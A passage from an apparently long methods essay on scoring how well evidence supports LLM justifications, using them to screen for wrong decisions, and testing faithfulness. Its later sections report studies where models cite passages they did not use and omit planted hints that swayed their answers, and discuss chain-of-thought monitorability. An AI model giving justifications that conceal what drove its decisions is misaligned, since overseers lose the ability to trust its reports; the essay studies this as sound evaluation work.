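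These errors can arise when the hidden quantity is more spread out in one group than in the other. For example, X's claims are often either fully supported or unsupported, while Y's cluster around the middle. The basic model can't reproduce this pattern, because a better system term always means more full support and less "no support". A version that allows different spreads fits the shares exactly. If the hidden quantity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for X, then Y has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.19. X therefore has the higher mean on the hidden scale, although Y scores higher on the usual average.

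That doesn't prove X is the better system. Any two sets of three-level shares with some claims at every level would fit this version exactly, so we can't use the data to test the assumption of a bell curve. Users may also care about something other than the hidden mean. Someone who mainly wants to avoid unsupported claims should prefer Y. The average is a legitimate summary if researchers present the weights openly as what each level is worth to the user. Liddell and Kruschke's objection applies when researchers treat the average as a measurement of underlying quality.

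Defenders of averages reply that they often work well in practice. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* reports simulations in which standard tests performed well on ratings that did not follow a bell curve. The tests had slightly less power than with continuous data, but samples about 25% larger would make up the difference. This result concerns the shape of the distribution, so it doesn't answer the objection about unequal spread.

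Sönning and colleagues compared averages with an ordinal model on survey data from 500 speakers of Maltese English. The speakers reported which word they used from pairs such as "package" and "parcel", on a five-level scale from always one to always the other. The two methods put 63 pairs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was lower, at 0.90, for how preferences changed with speakers' year of birth. Many pairs were already near the British end of the scale, which left little room for the averages to show a trend. Support scores could have the same problem when most claims already have full support, because the averages would understate further improvement.

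The case for averages is weaker when samples are small. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated evaluations of generated text with the variation found in real ratings. Ordinal models detected true differences more often than models that treated ratings as measurements, and did about as well with 50 items as the others did with 100. But the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which gave the ordinal models an advantage.

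An average is reasonable when there are many documents, raters use all the levels, and one system leads at every cutoff on the scale. In other cases, researchers should also fit an ordinal model. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out that checking whether an average is justified often requires fitting an ordinal model anyway.

### Claims from the same document

Claims about the same trial tend to succeed or fail together. A model that misreads a passage may make several false claims about it, so 300 claims about 100 trials contain less information than 300 claims about 300 trials. A standard approximation divides the number of claims by

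1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of claims per document and r is the correlation between grades from the same document. With three claims per trial and a correlation of 0.4, the divisor is 1.8, and 300 claims are worth about 167 independent ones.

The table below applies this to X and Y, with 300 claims from each. For simplicity, it treats the two systems' results as unrelated.

| Difference, in percentage points | Estimate | 95% interval, ignoring trials | 95% interval, allowing for trials |
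|---|---|---|---|
| Average at weight 0.5, Y over X | 2.5 | −4 to 9 | −6 to 11 |
| Average at weight 0.3, X over Y | 4.5 | −2 to 11 | −5 to 14 |
| Full support, X over Y | 15 | 7 to 23 | 4 to 26 |
| No support, X over Y | 20 | 14 to 26 | 12 to 28 |

Neither system clearly leads on the average, but X clearly has more fully supported claims and more unsupported ones. The distribution gives a firmer and more useful result than the average.

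In practice, the two systems have usually worked on the same documents, and the analysis should take that into account. A *paired bootstrap* does so by resampling whole documents:

1. Draw 100 trials at random from the 100 in the study, allowing repeats.
2. For each trial drawn, keep all the claims from both systems.
3. Calculate the difference between the systems.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

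Drawing individual claims instead of whole documents would usually make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole documents also requires a reasonable number of them, since 1,000 claims about five trials still provide only five trials to draw from. An ordinal model with a term for each document is an alternative.

The TREC 2024 scores show why intervals matter. On the 22 topics that human assessors labelled from scratch, the submission UWCrag had a precision of 0.717 and one of its rivals had 0.709. On the other 14 topics, where assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels, the rival led by 0.772 to 0.724. The difference in topics may not be the only reason the order changed, since the labelling conditions also differed. But the scores were published without intervals, so readers couldn't see how uncertain UWCrag's lead on the first 22 topics was.

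A project that compares many systems also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because some differences will look convincing by chance. The protocol by Tempest-Walters specifies in advance a paired bootstrap, a margin of 0.05 for deciding whether one method is no worse than another, and the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

Researchers also have to decide whether to weight each claim or each justification equally. If one justification has evidence for nine of its ten claims and another has evidence for neither of its two, the score is 75% by claim and 45% by justification. Scoring by claim gives long justifications more influence. Scoring by justification is usually better when each justification leads to one decision.

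### Missing justifications

Sometimes a model gives a decision without reasons. Suppose it justifies 80 of 100 decisions, and those justifications average 0.75. If the 20 missing justifications count as 0, the score falls to 0.60. Leaving them out rewards a model for giving no reasons in difficult cases, while counting them as 0 mixes poor support with missing reasons. A report should give both scores and the number of missing justifications.

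A missing grade is a different problem, because the justification exists and may be good. If raters ran out of time to grade those 20, the true average could be anywhere from 0.60, if none has any support, to 0.80, if all have full support. Treating missing grades as zeros can badly distort a ranking. At TREC 2024, the submission webis-manual ranked last of 45 by human labels, with a precision of about 0.1, but 19th by GPT-4o's labels, with 0.70. The published results list its average answer length as 1.7 sentences under the human labels and 14.1 under GPT-4o's, which suggests that most of its answers had no human labels and counted as zero.

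### What a report should state

Evaluations often leave out basic facts. Howcroft and Rieser cite a survey of research on text generation in which only 55% of papers stated how many people took part. For support scores, readers need at least the following:

- the unit scored, the evidence used, and the numbers of documents, justifications and claims
- the full rubric, the number of raters per item, and the version and prompt of any LLM judge
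- agreement and repeatability, with the table of counts behind them
- the number of claims at each level for each system, with contradictions and failed decisive claims counted separately
- how many justifications or grades are missing, why, and how the analysis treats them
- the weight for "partial", when the researchers chose it, and the results at other weights
- whether claims or documents count equally
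- an interval for each difference between systems, with the method and the number of comparisons

The main result for X and Y could then read: "We graded 300 claims from each system about the same 100 trials. X had 180 claims with full support, 30 with partial support and 90 with none. Y had 135, 135 and 30. X leads if a partly supported claim counts for less than 0.43 of a fully supported one, and Y leads if it counts for more. X's lead is not clear at a weight of 0.3, nor is Y's at 0.5."

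## Whether well-supported justifications come with accurate decisions

The scores for X and Y measure how well the evidence supports their claims, not how often their decisions are right. Many people who collect such scores hope the two are correlated. If wrong decisions tend to have poorly supported justifications, a reviewer who can't check every decision can start with those whose justifications score low.

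### An example with 400 decisions

In an invented example, a model makes 400 decisions and gets 320 right. Raters grade how well the evidence supports each justification, without knowing which decisions were right.

| Support | Decisions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 240 | 216 | 24 | 90% |
| Partial | 100 | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| None | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Total | 400 | 320 | 80 | 80% |

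Accuracy falls with each step down in support, so the score is informative. But 24 of the 80 errors (30%) have fully supported justifications. That 30% matters more than the 90% to someone trying to catch errors, but less to someone relying on a single decision.

In the trial example, a model can fully support its justification and still make the wrong decision if it leaves out the extension or misapplies the 24-week rule. A slip such as writing 221 adults instead of 212 can lower the score without affecting the decision. Zhou and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in medical answers. In one case, flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, and in another, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned partly correctly but got the answer wrong.

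Suppose a reviewer checks some of the decisions and corrects every error among them.

| Decisions checked | Checks | Errors caught | Checks per error | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 87.5% |
| Anything below full support | 160 | 56 | 2.9 | 94% |
| All | 400 | 80 | 5.0 | 100% |

A random selection of 160 decisions would contain about 32 errors, so the score helps the reviewer catch 24 more with the same number of checks. The reviewer still checks 104 decisions that were right.

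The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well a score separates right decisions from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 320 × 80 = 25,600 such pairs. The right decision has the higher score in 14,316 of them, and 8,008 are ties:

AUC = (14,316 + 8,008 / 2) / 25,600 = 0.72

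An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the number of checks a reviewer needs to find each error does. Suppose a better model gets 95% of decisions right, and the grades for its right and wrong decisions follow the same proportions as before. The AUC is still 0.72, but about 138 decisions now fall below full support and only 14 of them are wrong. The reviewer therefore has to check about ten decisions to find each error, instead of three.

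### What can distort the link

Careless rating makes the link between support and accuracy look weaker than it is. If raters grade a quarter of the justifications at random, using the three levels in their usual proportions, accuracy becomes 87.5% for full support, 75.5% for partial and 57.5% for none. The gap between full and no support shrinks from 40 points to 30, and the AUC falls to 0.66. Two raters who were independently careless in this way would have a kappa of 0.56, which is no worse than in many published studies. Random mistakes in the answer key also make the link look weaker.

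Differences in difficulty can create a correlation between support and accuracy even when support has no effect on accuracy. Suppose there are 300 easy cases and 100 hard ones. The model gets 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones right, however well it supports its reasons. It also finds better evidence in easy cases.

| Support | Right in easy cases | Right in hard cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
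| Full | 216 of 240 | – | 90% |
| Partial | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% |
| None | – | 30 of 60 | 50% |

The totals are the same as in the original table, but support now predicts accuracy only because it reflects difficulty. If nobody knew which cases were hard, the score could still help reviewers choose which ones to check. If someone did know, checking the 100 hard cases would catch 50 errors, or one for every two cases checked. Getting the model to cite better evidence would not make its decisions more accurate. Researchers can test whether difficulty explains the link between support and accuracy by comparing support levels among cases of similar difficulty, or by having several models decide the same cases.

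Raters who know the correct answers can make the score look like a better screen than it is. Suppose they search harder for flaws in the justifications of wrong decisions and downgrade eight of the 24 fully supported ones to partial. The score now appears to miss 16 errors instead of 24, and the AUC rises to 0.76. The flaws may be real, but when the score is used as a screen, raters don't yet know the answers and would not search those eight any harder than the rest.

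Part of the link between justification scores and accuracy can also come from the rubric. If a rater counts a wrong decision as an unsupported claim, every wrong decision automatically lowers the justification score.

### Doctors' checks of GPT-4 and GPT-4V

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*. They had GPT-4 diagnose patients described in questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed. GPT-4 had to list possible diagnoses and reason its way to one. Two of the researchers, both physicians, then checked 100 of its rationales for false statements and faulty logic, without seeing the question, the correct answer or GPT-4's grade. They found errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

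A reviewer sees the rationale but doesn't know whether the answer is right, so they need to know how often answers are right when the rationale has a flaw and when it doesn't. The published figures are consistent with 17 wrong answers, 11 of them with flawed rationales, and 83 right answers, 15 of them with flawed rationales. With those counts, GPT-4 would have been right 58% of the time when its rationale had a flaw and 92% of the time when it didn't. Checking the 26 answers with flawed rationales would have caught 11 of the 17 errors.

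The 65% is imprecise because there were so few wrong answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 83%. One of the figures for right answers must be a mistake. The paper gives an average of 0.11 errors per rationale, but if 18% of the rationales had at least one error, the average must be at least 0.18.

Hiding the question made it harder for the physicians to work out the right diagnosis, but it also prevented them from comparing the rationale with the patient's details, so they would have missed an invented symptom. The study is therefore evidence about the rationales' medical accuracy and logic, and only indirectly about whether the patient's details supported them.

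In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. For each question, the model described the picture, recalled relevant medical knowledge and then reasoned to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties, who had the official answer and explanation, graded each of these three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

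GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, but physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the justification for 35.5% of these correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of them, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

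The 35.5% isn't comparable with the 18% for GPT-4. The physicians could find fault with any of three parts, including an image description, and could mark a part as partially correct for missing a minor detail. Knowing the correct answer could have made them stricter, because the official explanation gave them specific points to look for, or more lenient when the model's answer was right. The written anchor for "incorrect" reasoning describes it as "leading to an incorrect conclusion", so that grade is hard to give when the answer is right.

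Judging whether flaws are a sign of error requires the flaw rate for wrong answers as well as right ones. For medical knowledge, the published figures allow a rough estimate. Jin and colleagues put the overall flaw rate between 11.6% and 13.0% and the rate for right answers at 8.9%, so the rate for wrong answers must have been roughly 24% to 32%. Savage and colleagues also found that flaws were more common with wrong answers, although the raters in the Jin study knew the answers.

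Jin and colleagues also found that the physicians who answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more flaws. The rank correlation was 0.92, but it comes from only nine physicians, each of whom judged a different specialty. If skill explains the correlation, weaker raters will give full marks to more wrong decisions.

### What newer models show

GPT-4 and GPT-4V both date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested newer open models on Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. The models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Some right answers came with a wrong reason for rejecting another option:

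| Model | Share of right answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 12% to 29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 15% | 9% to 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 7% to 24% |

The larger models did better, but the figure for Gemma-3-27B may be too high. Asking it for a reason for every option cut its accuracy from 77% to 62%. The count may have left out questions on which its reasoning was faulty, because it now answered them incorrectly. The LLM judge that graded the reasons also made mistakes. For one question, it marked three models' reasons as wrong even though a physician had given the same reason.

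The models were about as confident in right answers with wrong reasons as in right answers with sound reasons, so reading the reasons provides information that confidence doesn't. But the comparison included only right answers, so it can't show whether that information helps to find wrong answers.

An explanation's fluency doesn't show whether it is correct. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two Qwen models' explanations for one medical question. Both have the same length, form and confident tone, but one contains a false anatomical fact and reaches the wrong answer. A reviewer would have to check that fact to tell which explanation is wrong.

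Even careful checking of a model's justifications is of limited use for finding wrong decisions when right decisions often come with flawed reasons. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, describes a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed correctly 95% of the time, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its reasoning. If both figures describe the same cases, then out of every 100 cases, about 68 had flawed reasoning and at most five of those had a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who checked only the flawed cases would need at least about 14 checks, on average, to find each wrong diagnosis, compared with 20 when checking cases at random.

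How well a score identifies wrong decisions therefore depends on the rubric. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) holds that a right answer should score poorly if its reasoning is invalid, incomplete or even inefficient. That suits an assessment of reasoning, but using such scores to find wrong decisions would produce many false alarms. Scores for other properties can even be higher for wrong answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a measure of faithfulness averaged 0.40 for wrong clinical answers and 0.21 for right ones.

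### Approved reasoning and inverted conditions

Experts can also approve of a model's reasoning without learning much about how reliable its decisions are. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a multiple-choice test from 118 rules for monitoring industrial equipment such as boilers and chillers. Each question describes the sensor readings that triggered an alert and usually asks which inspection or repair fits them best.

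Five experts rated 27 of Mistral Large's rationales from 0 to 10 for technical accuracy and for relevance to a technician's work. Most of the ratings were favourable, but Mistral Large answered only 66% of the test's questions correctly. If those 27 questions were typical, the model got about nine of them wrong, and the experts must have approved of the reasoning behind some wrong answers. Comparing the ratings for right and wrong answers would show whether the experts had noticed a difference.

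The subject may be hard to judge. Nine engineering practitioners who took a sample of the test averaged 45%. People who can't tell which repair is right may also struggle to spot a bad argument for one.

De Silva and colleagues then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80°F", for example, would become "below 80°F". They added "None of the above", which was now the only right answer. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original test, still gave the old answer to 63% of the altered questions and the right one to 21%. None of the eight models chose "None of the above" more than 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often recognise the general pattern of a rule without evaluating its conditions. Some of the old answers may still have been reasonable, since a faulty valve can make a room too hot or too cold, but the researchers checked the altered questions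 by hand.

Mistral Large was not among the eight models, so the study doesn't show the same model winning the experts' approval and then failing the inversion test. But it shows why approval on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how a model will handle unusual ones. If the reasoning fits the usual version of a rule, experts can't tell whether the model read the conditions.

A support score might do better here. If a rationale treated the temperature as too high when the sensor showed it was too low, a rater who compared the two would catch the contradiction. The same rater could miss the error if the rationale stated the temperature correctly and then recommended the wrong repair. Grading rationales for both the original and the reversed questions would show how often each happens.

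### Finding the right passages and still getting it wrong

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested whether models that pick the right evidence also make the right decisions. The study used 300 items from each of five datasets in which human annotators had marked the relevant passages. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro first quoted passages as evidence and then chose a label, such as whether a scientific abstract supports a claim.

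The table gives the results for GPT-4. The F1 score measures how closely its quotations match the passages the annotators marked, and is 1 when they are identical. The last column gives the wrong labels for which GPT-4 still found most of the marked passages, by the researchers' measure.

| Dataset and task | Match, right labels | Match, wrong labels | Wrong despite finding the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
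| SciFact: scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 | 38 of 50 |
| WikiAttack: personal attacks in comments | 0.85 | 0.15 | 72 of 77 |
| Evidence Inference: comparing treatments | 0.62 | 0.38 | 8 of 19 |
| MultiRC: reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 | 26 of 41 |
| HealthFC: health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 | 11 of 55 |

Gemini had similarly large gaps on SciFact and WikiAttack, but no clear gap on the other three datasets. Some of its F1 scores there are hard to interpret because they are higher than the published precision and recall allow.

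Elbakian and Carton see the strong link on some datasets as a hopeful sign for people who want to verify a model's decisions through its evidence. However, the scoring method may partly explain the two largest gaps. In WikiAttack, annotators marked passages only in comments that were attacks. If GPT-4 mislabels a harmless comment as an attack and quotes words from it as evidence, there is no marked passage to match, so the quotation scores zero. SciFact has the same problem with abstracts that contain no information about the claim. On both datasets, GPT-4's wrong labels came with high recall and very low precision, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

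MultiRC is a cleaner test because every question has marked passages. The gap there is much smaller. GPT-4 had found most of the marked passages for 26 of its 41 wrong answers. In 17 of those cases, it still answered wrongly when the researchers pointed out the marked passages in its prompt, so it had evidently misread the evidence rather than overlooked it. A score for choosing the right passages would not detect such errors. A rater could catch some of them by comparing a written reason with the passage, but these models only supplied quotations.

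This method also can't be used to screen new decisions, because people must first mark the relevant passages, and anyone who has done that for a case could usually decide it too. A support score needs only the passages that the model cites.

### Forecasts and the reasons people gave for them

The largest study of explanations and accuracy concerns people rather than models. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for events such as the resumption of talks with North Korea, and many wrote a short rationale.

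The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). They compared each forecast's score with that of the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. An earlier median of 60% scores 0.16, so the forecast beats it by 0.12. This comparison removes much of the effect of difficulty, because the median also scores badly on hard questions.

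GPT-4o graded each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 markers of good or bad reasoning, such as the use of statistics, oversimplification and extreme confidence. A regression then combined the markers into a single score, weighted to predict accuracy. In the main analysis, this score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis. Low correlations are normal for individual forecasts because of luck, since a sensible forecast of 10% will look bad one time in ten. Averaging over a forecaster's whole season raised the correlation to 0.51.

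During the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales using a five-point scale for usefulness and a checklist of good forecasting practice. To compare these ratings with the composite, the researchers fitted the composite to the first three seasons and applied it to the last. They later repeated the comparison on a second dataset without refitting the composite.

| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | Model-scored composite |
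|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 5,190 forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, 141 forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second dataset, 42,809 forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Second dataset, 2,221 forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, the raters seem to have rewarded the wrong things. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's word count, but length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy (−0.03). The raters gave hardly any weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast once the researchers controlled for the other markers.

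Disagreement among the raters isn't enough to explain the low correlation. Any two raters had a correlation of only 0.33, but each rationale had about 11 ratings on average. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.84. Even if every rationale had only three ratings, the minimum, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only from 0.07 to about 0.09.

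The comparison between the composite and the human ratings is not entirely fair. The researchers fitted the composite to accuracy, whereas the human ratings measured usefulness and were not fitted to accuracy. GPT-4o's input also included each forecaster's probability, which the raters didn't see. In the main analysis, the marker with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast and the rationale agreed, which the raters couldn't judge without the probability. GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of some of these old events.

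The second dataset avoids the last problem because its questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. It comes from a separate study with new forecasters and different questions, in which raters judged how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts. These raters also favoured long rationales, but their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did. The composite was still better at identifying accurate forecasters. The tournament result is therefore not evidence that models generally judge explanations better than people do.

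Both methods were better at detecting weak forecasts than at telling strong ones apart. The researchers sorted the tournament forecasts into nine equal groups by each score and compared the groups' average accuracy. From the lowest group to the third-lowest, accuracy rose by 0.05 for the human ratings and 0.13 for the composite. Within the middle and top thirds, it rose by only 0.03 for the composite and did not clearly change for the human ratings. In the second dataset, accuracy again rose most among the lowest-scoring groups for both methods, but the human ratings also distinguished between higher-scoring forecasts.

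The composite was therefore more useful for rejecting bad forecasts than for choosing the best ones. When the researchers took 30 forecasts on a question and kept only the 10 or 20 with the highest composite scores, the combined forecast hardly improved, especially when they used the median, which already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts. Ranking the forecasters by their past accuracy, or by their average composite score, worked better.

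These results may not apply to justifications that a model writes, because a model can produce a detailed rationale for almost any answer, while a person who knows little about a question will often write a short, vague one. Neither score measured how well evidence supported a rationale. GPT-4o graded whether a rationale relied on facts, but it had no sources to check them against.

### When the score works as a screen

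A support score works as a screen for wrong decisions when those decisions come with false or unsupported statements and correct ones rarely do. It works poorly when the model usually reads the evidence correctly but then misapplies a rule, because its statements about the evidence are still supported. It also works poorly when the justifications for most correct decisions contain some flaw, as in the arthritis study.

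A score catches more errors if it checks claims against the whole file, and it raises fewer false alarms if it flags only justifications in which a decisive claim lacks support.

Whether a screen is worth using also depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the work of checking. In the table of 400 decisions, a reviewer has to check an average of two unsupported decisions to find an error, about four partly supported ones, or ten fully supported ones. If missing an error is as bad as having to do six more checks, the reviewer should check everything below full support and leave the rest. If it is as bad as having to do 50 more, as it easily could be in medicine, the reviewer should check every decision and use the score only to decide which to check first.

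The project has to calculate these figures from its own decisions, and the same raters or judge that will do the screening must grade them before anyone knows the outcomes. The sample also needs enough errors. If 30% of 80 errors have fully supported justifications, the 95% interval for that share is about 21% to 41%. The project should also compare the support score with signals that are easier to obtain, such as the type of case or the model's confidence, because scoring support is worth the extra work only if it identifies errors that those signals don't.

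Once the screen is in use, the reviewer should still check a random sample of the fully supported decisions, without seeing their grades. A sample of 60 from the 240 in the example would contain about six errors. Finding six would put the error rate between roughly 5% and 20%, a range precise enough only to reveal a sharp rise after a change in the model or the cases.

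## What a high score does not show about how the model decided

Under the stricter rule, which counts only follow-up that every participant was due to complete, a model could correctly exclude the example trial and write that the trial "randomised 212 adults [P1] and followed them for 12 weeks, with an optional extension [P2]". P1 and P2 support every claim in that justification. The model may have excluded the trial after comparing the 12 weeks in P2 with the required 24. Or it may have excluded the trial because the abstract resembled others that reviewers reject, and then found passages to fit. The justification would be the same, so a grader who compares it with P1 and P2 would mark it as fully supported either way.

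### Deciding first and citing afterwards

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *post-rationalisation* for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. If a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so, the output is the same whether the model read the answer there or already knew it. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. Graders that check for support test only the first condition. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot meet the second.

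Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model built to answer with citations. They had it answer questions from Wikipedia passages, then copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

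Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model said Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Planted words attracted the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are lower than 57%, perhaps because the model, prompt and scoring all differed.

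The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

### Changing the evidence

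A more direct test is to change the evidence behind the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. When choosing what to edit, it helps to ask a question from *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), which is whether changing only this piece of evidence could change the decision that the rule requires. For the example trial under the stricter rule, changing the length of follow-up could change that decision, but changing the exact headcount could not.

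| Edit | Decision the rule requires |
|---|---|
| P2: everyone was due to complete 30 weeks | Include |
| P2: the same facts in other words | Exclude |
| P2: the optional extension runs to 52 weeks | Exclude |
| P1: 221 adults instead of 212 | Exclude |

The tester makes the same edit wherever the file mentions the fact, and runs each version several times because a model's decisions can vary between runs. Suppose the model excludes the reworded version in 19 of 20 runs. If it excludes the 30-week version in only 2 of 20, its decision depends on the length of follow-up. If it still excludes that version in 17, the stated reason made little difference, and something the justification omits was probably enough for the exclusion. The clinical-trial matcher ZSPM, described earlier, had this problem, because it reversed its decision after only about a quarter of such edits.

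Deleting P2 is a weaker test than altering it. The rule gives no clear answer when the follow-up is unknown, so the model might still exclude the trial for a different reason. *MM-SCALE* (2026), which replaced images with a grey patch to test models' moral judgements, warns that a decision may also change because the altered input is unlike anything the model normally sees.

Even a well-chosen edit shows only whether the decision depends on the evidence, not how the model used it. In the example, a model that compares the follow-up with 24 weeks would change its decision, but so might one that rejects any trial with "12 weeks" in its abstract. Trying 23 and 25 weeks would help to distinguish them. An unchanged decision is ambiguous when the model can reach the same answer another way. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) removes one piece of information at a time and counts it as having no influence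 if the model would give the same answer without it. By that measure, the document about Berlin has no influence on a model that has already learned the answer, even if the model read it.

Uncited passages need testing too. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly said two film directors had the same nationality and cited exactly the right two documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations.

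Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models on legal questions. They kept the facts of each case but swapped the legal authority, for example by asking whether the facts violated the ban on torture instead of the right to private life. Across the whole study, models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. On European human-rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, swapping the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. Some of these changes may be noise, because rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in one set of human-rights cases.

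An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, because the same facts can violate both provisions or neither. In a separate test on US precedents, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe", which changed at most 22% of answers. But the unchanged surrounding text may have been enough to justify the original answer. Each comparison also used only about 30 cases. The results are good evidence that a model can name the right law without its verdict depending on it, but they give only a rough idea of how often this happens.

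### Planting a cue

Another test adds a cue that should not matter and checks whether the justification mentions it. In the screening example, the file could contain a note that a senior reviewer expects to exclude the trial. If the model includes the trial without the note and excludes it with the note, the note affected the decision. But a justification that cites only P1 and P2 could still earn full support.

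*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models were swayed by cues they never mentioned in their reasoning, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed justification may still be incomplete.

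Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 40% to 90%. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, and the final answer is often all that a grader sees. Young suggests that models suppress the admission, but a short final answer leaves out much of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword search also counts hints that the model mentions and then rejects.

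These rates depend on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users, agreement between two of the methods, measured by kappa, was as low as 0.06.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. They tested three small models and found that in at least 80% of cases where a hint succeeded, the reasoning did not mention it. But when they replaced some of that reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, so the text played a part in the decision. In other tests, they found that reasoning could pass on part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

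They also had the models write many explanations for each question. When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it about 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that a single explanation is often incomplete. But if each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would still mention it about 90% of the time, and someone who read only one would usually not learn of the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or formatting, writing more explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention.

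A model that mentions a planted influence in its justification can report that influence, but it may not report the ordinary ones nobody planted. If the justification omits a planted influence that mattered, it is incomplete, though the reasons it does give may still have played a part in the decision.

Developers have no common way of reporting such tests. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results but use different methods, while Google DeepMind covers the subject in research papers but not systematically in its safety reports. The paper proposes a standard set of tests using planted cues, edits to the reasoning and paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing can show whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

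### Comparing the model with a narrator

In this test, a narrator is a model that receives the passages and the finished decision and writes a justification for that decision. It took no part in the decision, so it can't report how the decision was made. Graders score its justifications mixed in with the original ones, without knowing which are which.

If the two sets score equally well, the score is not evidence about the process, because text with no connection to the process can score just as well. If the originals score higher, the difference could come from information about the process, but the original model may also just write better or have read more of the file.

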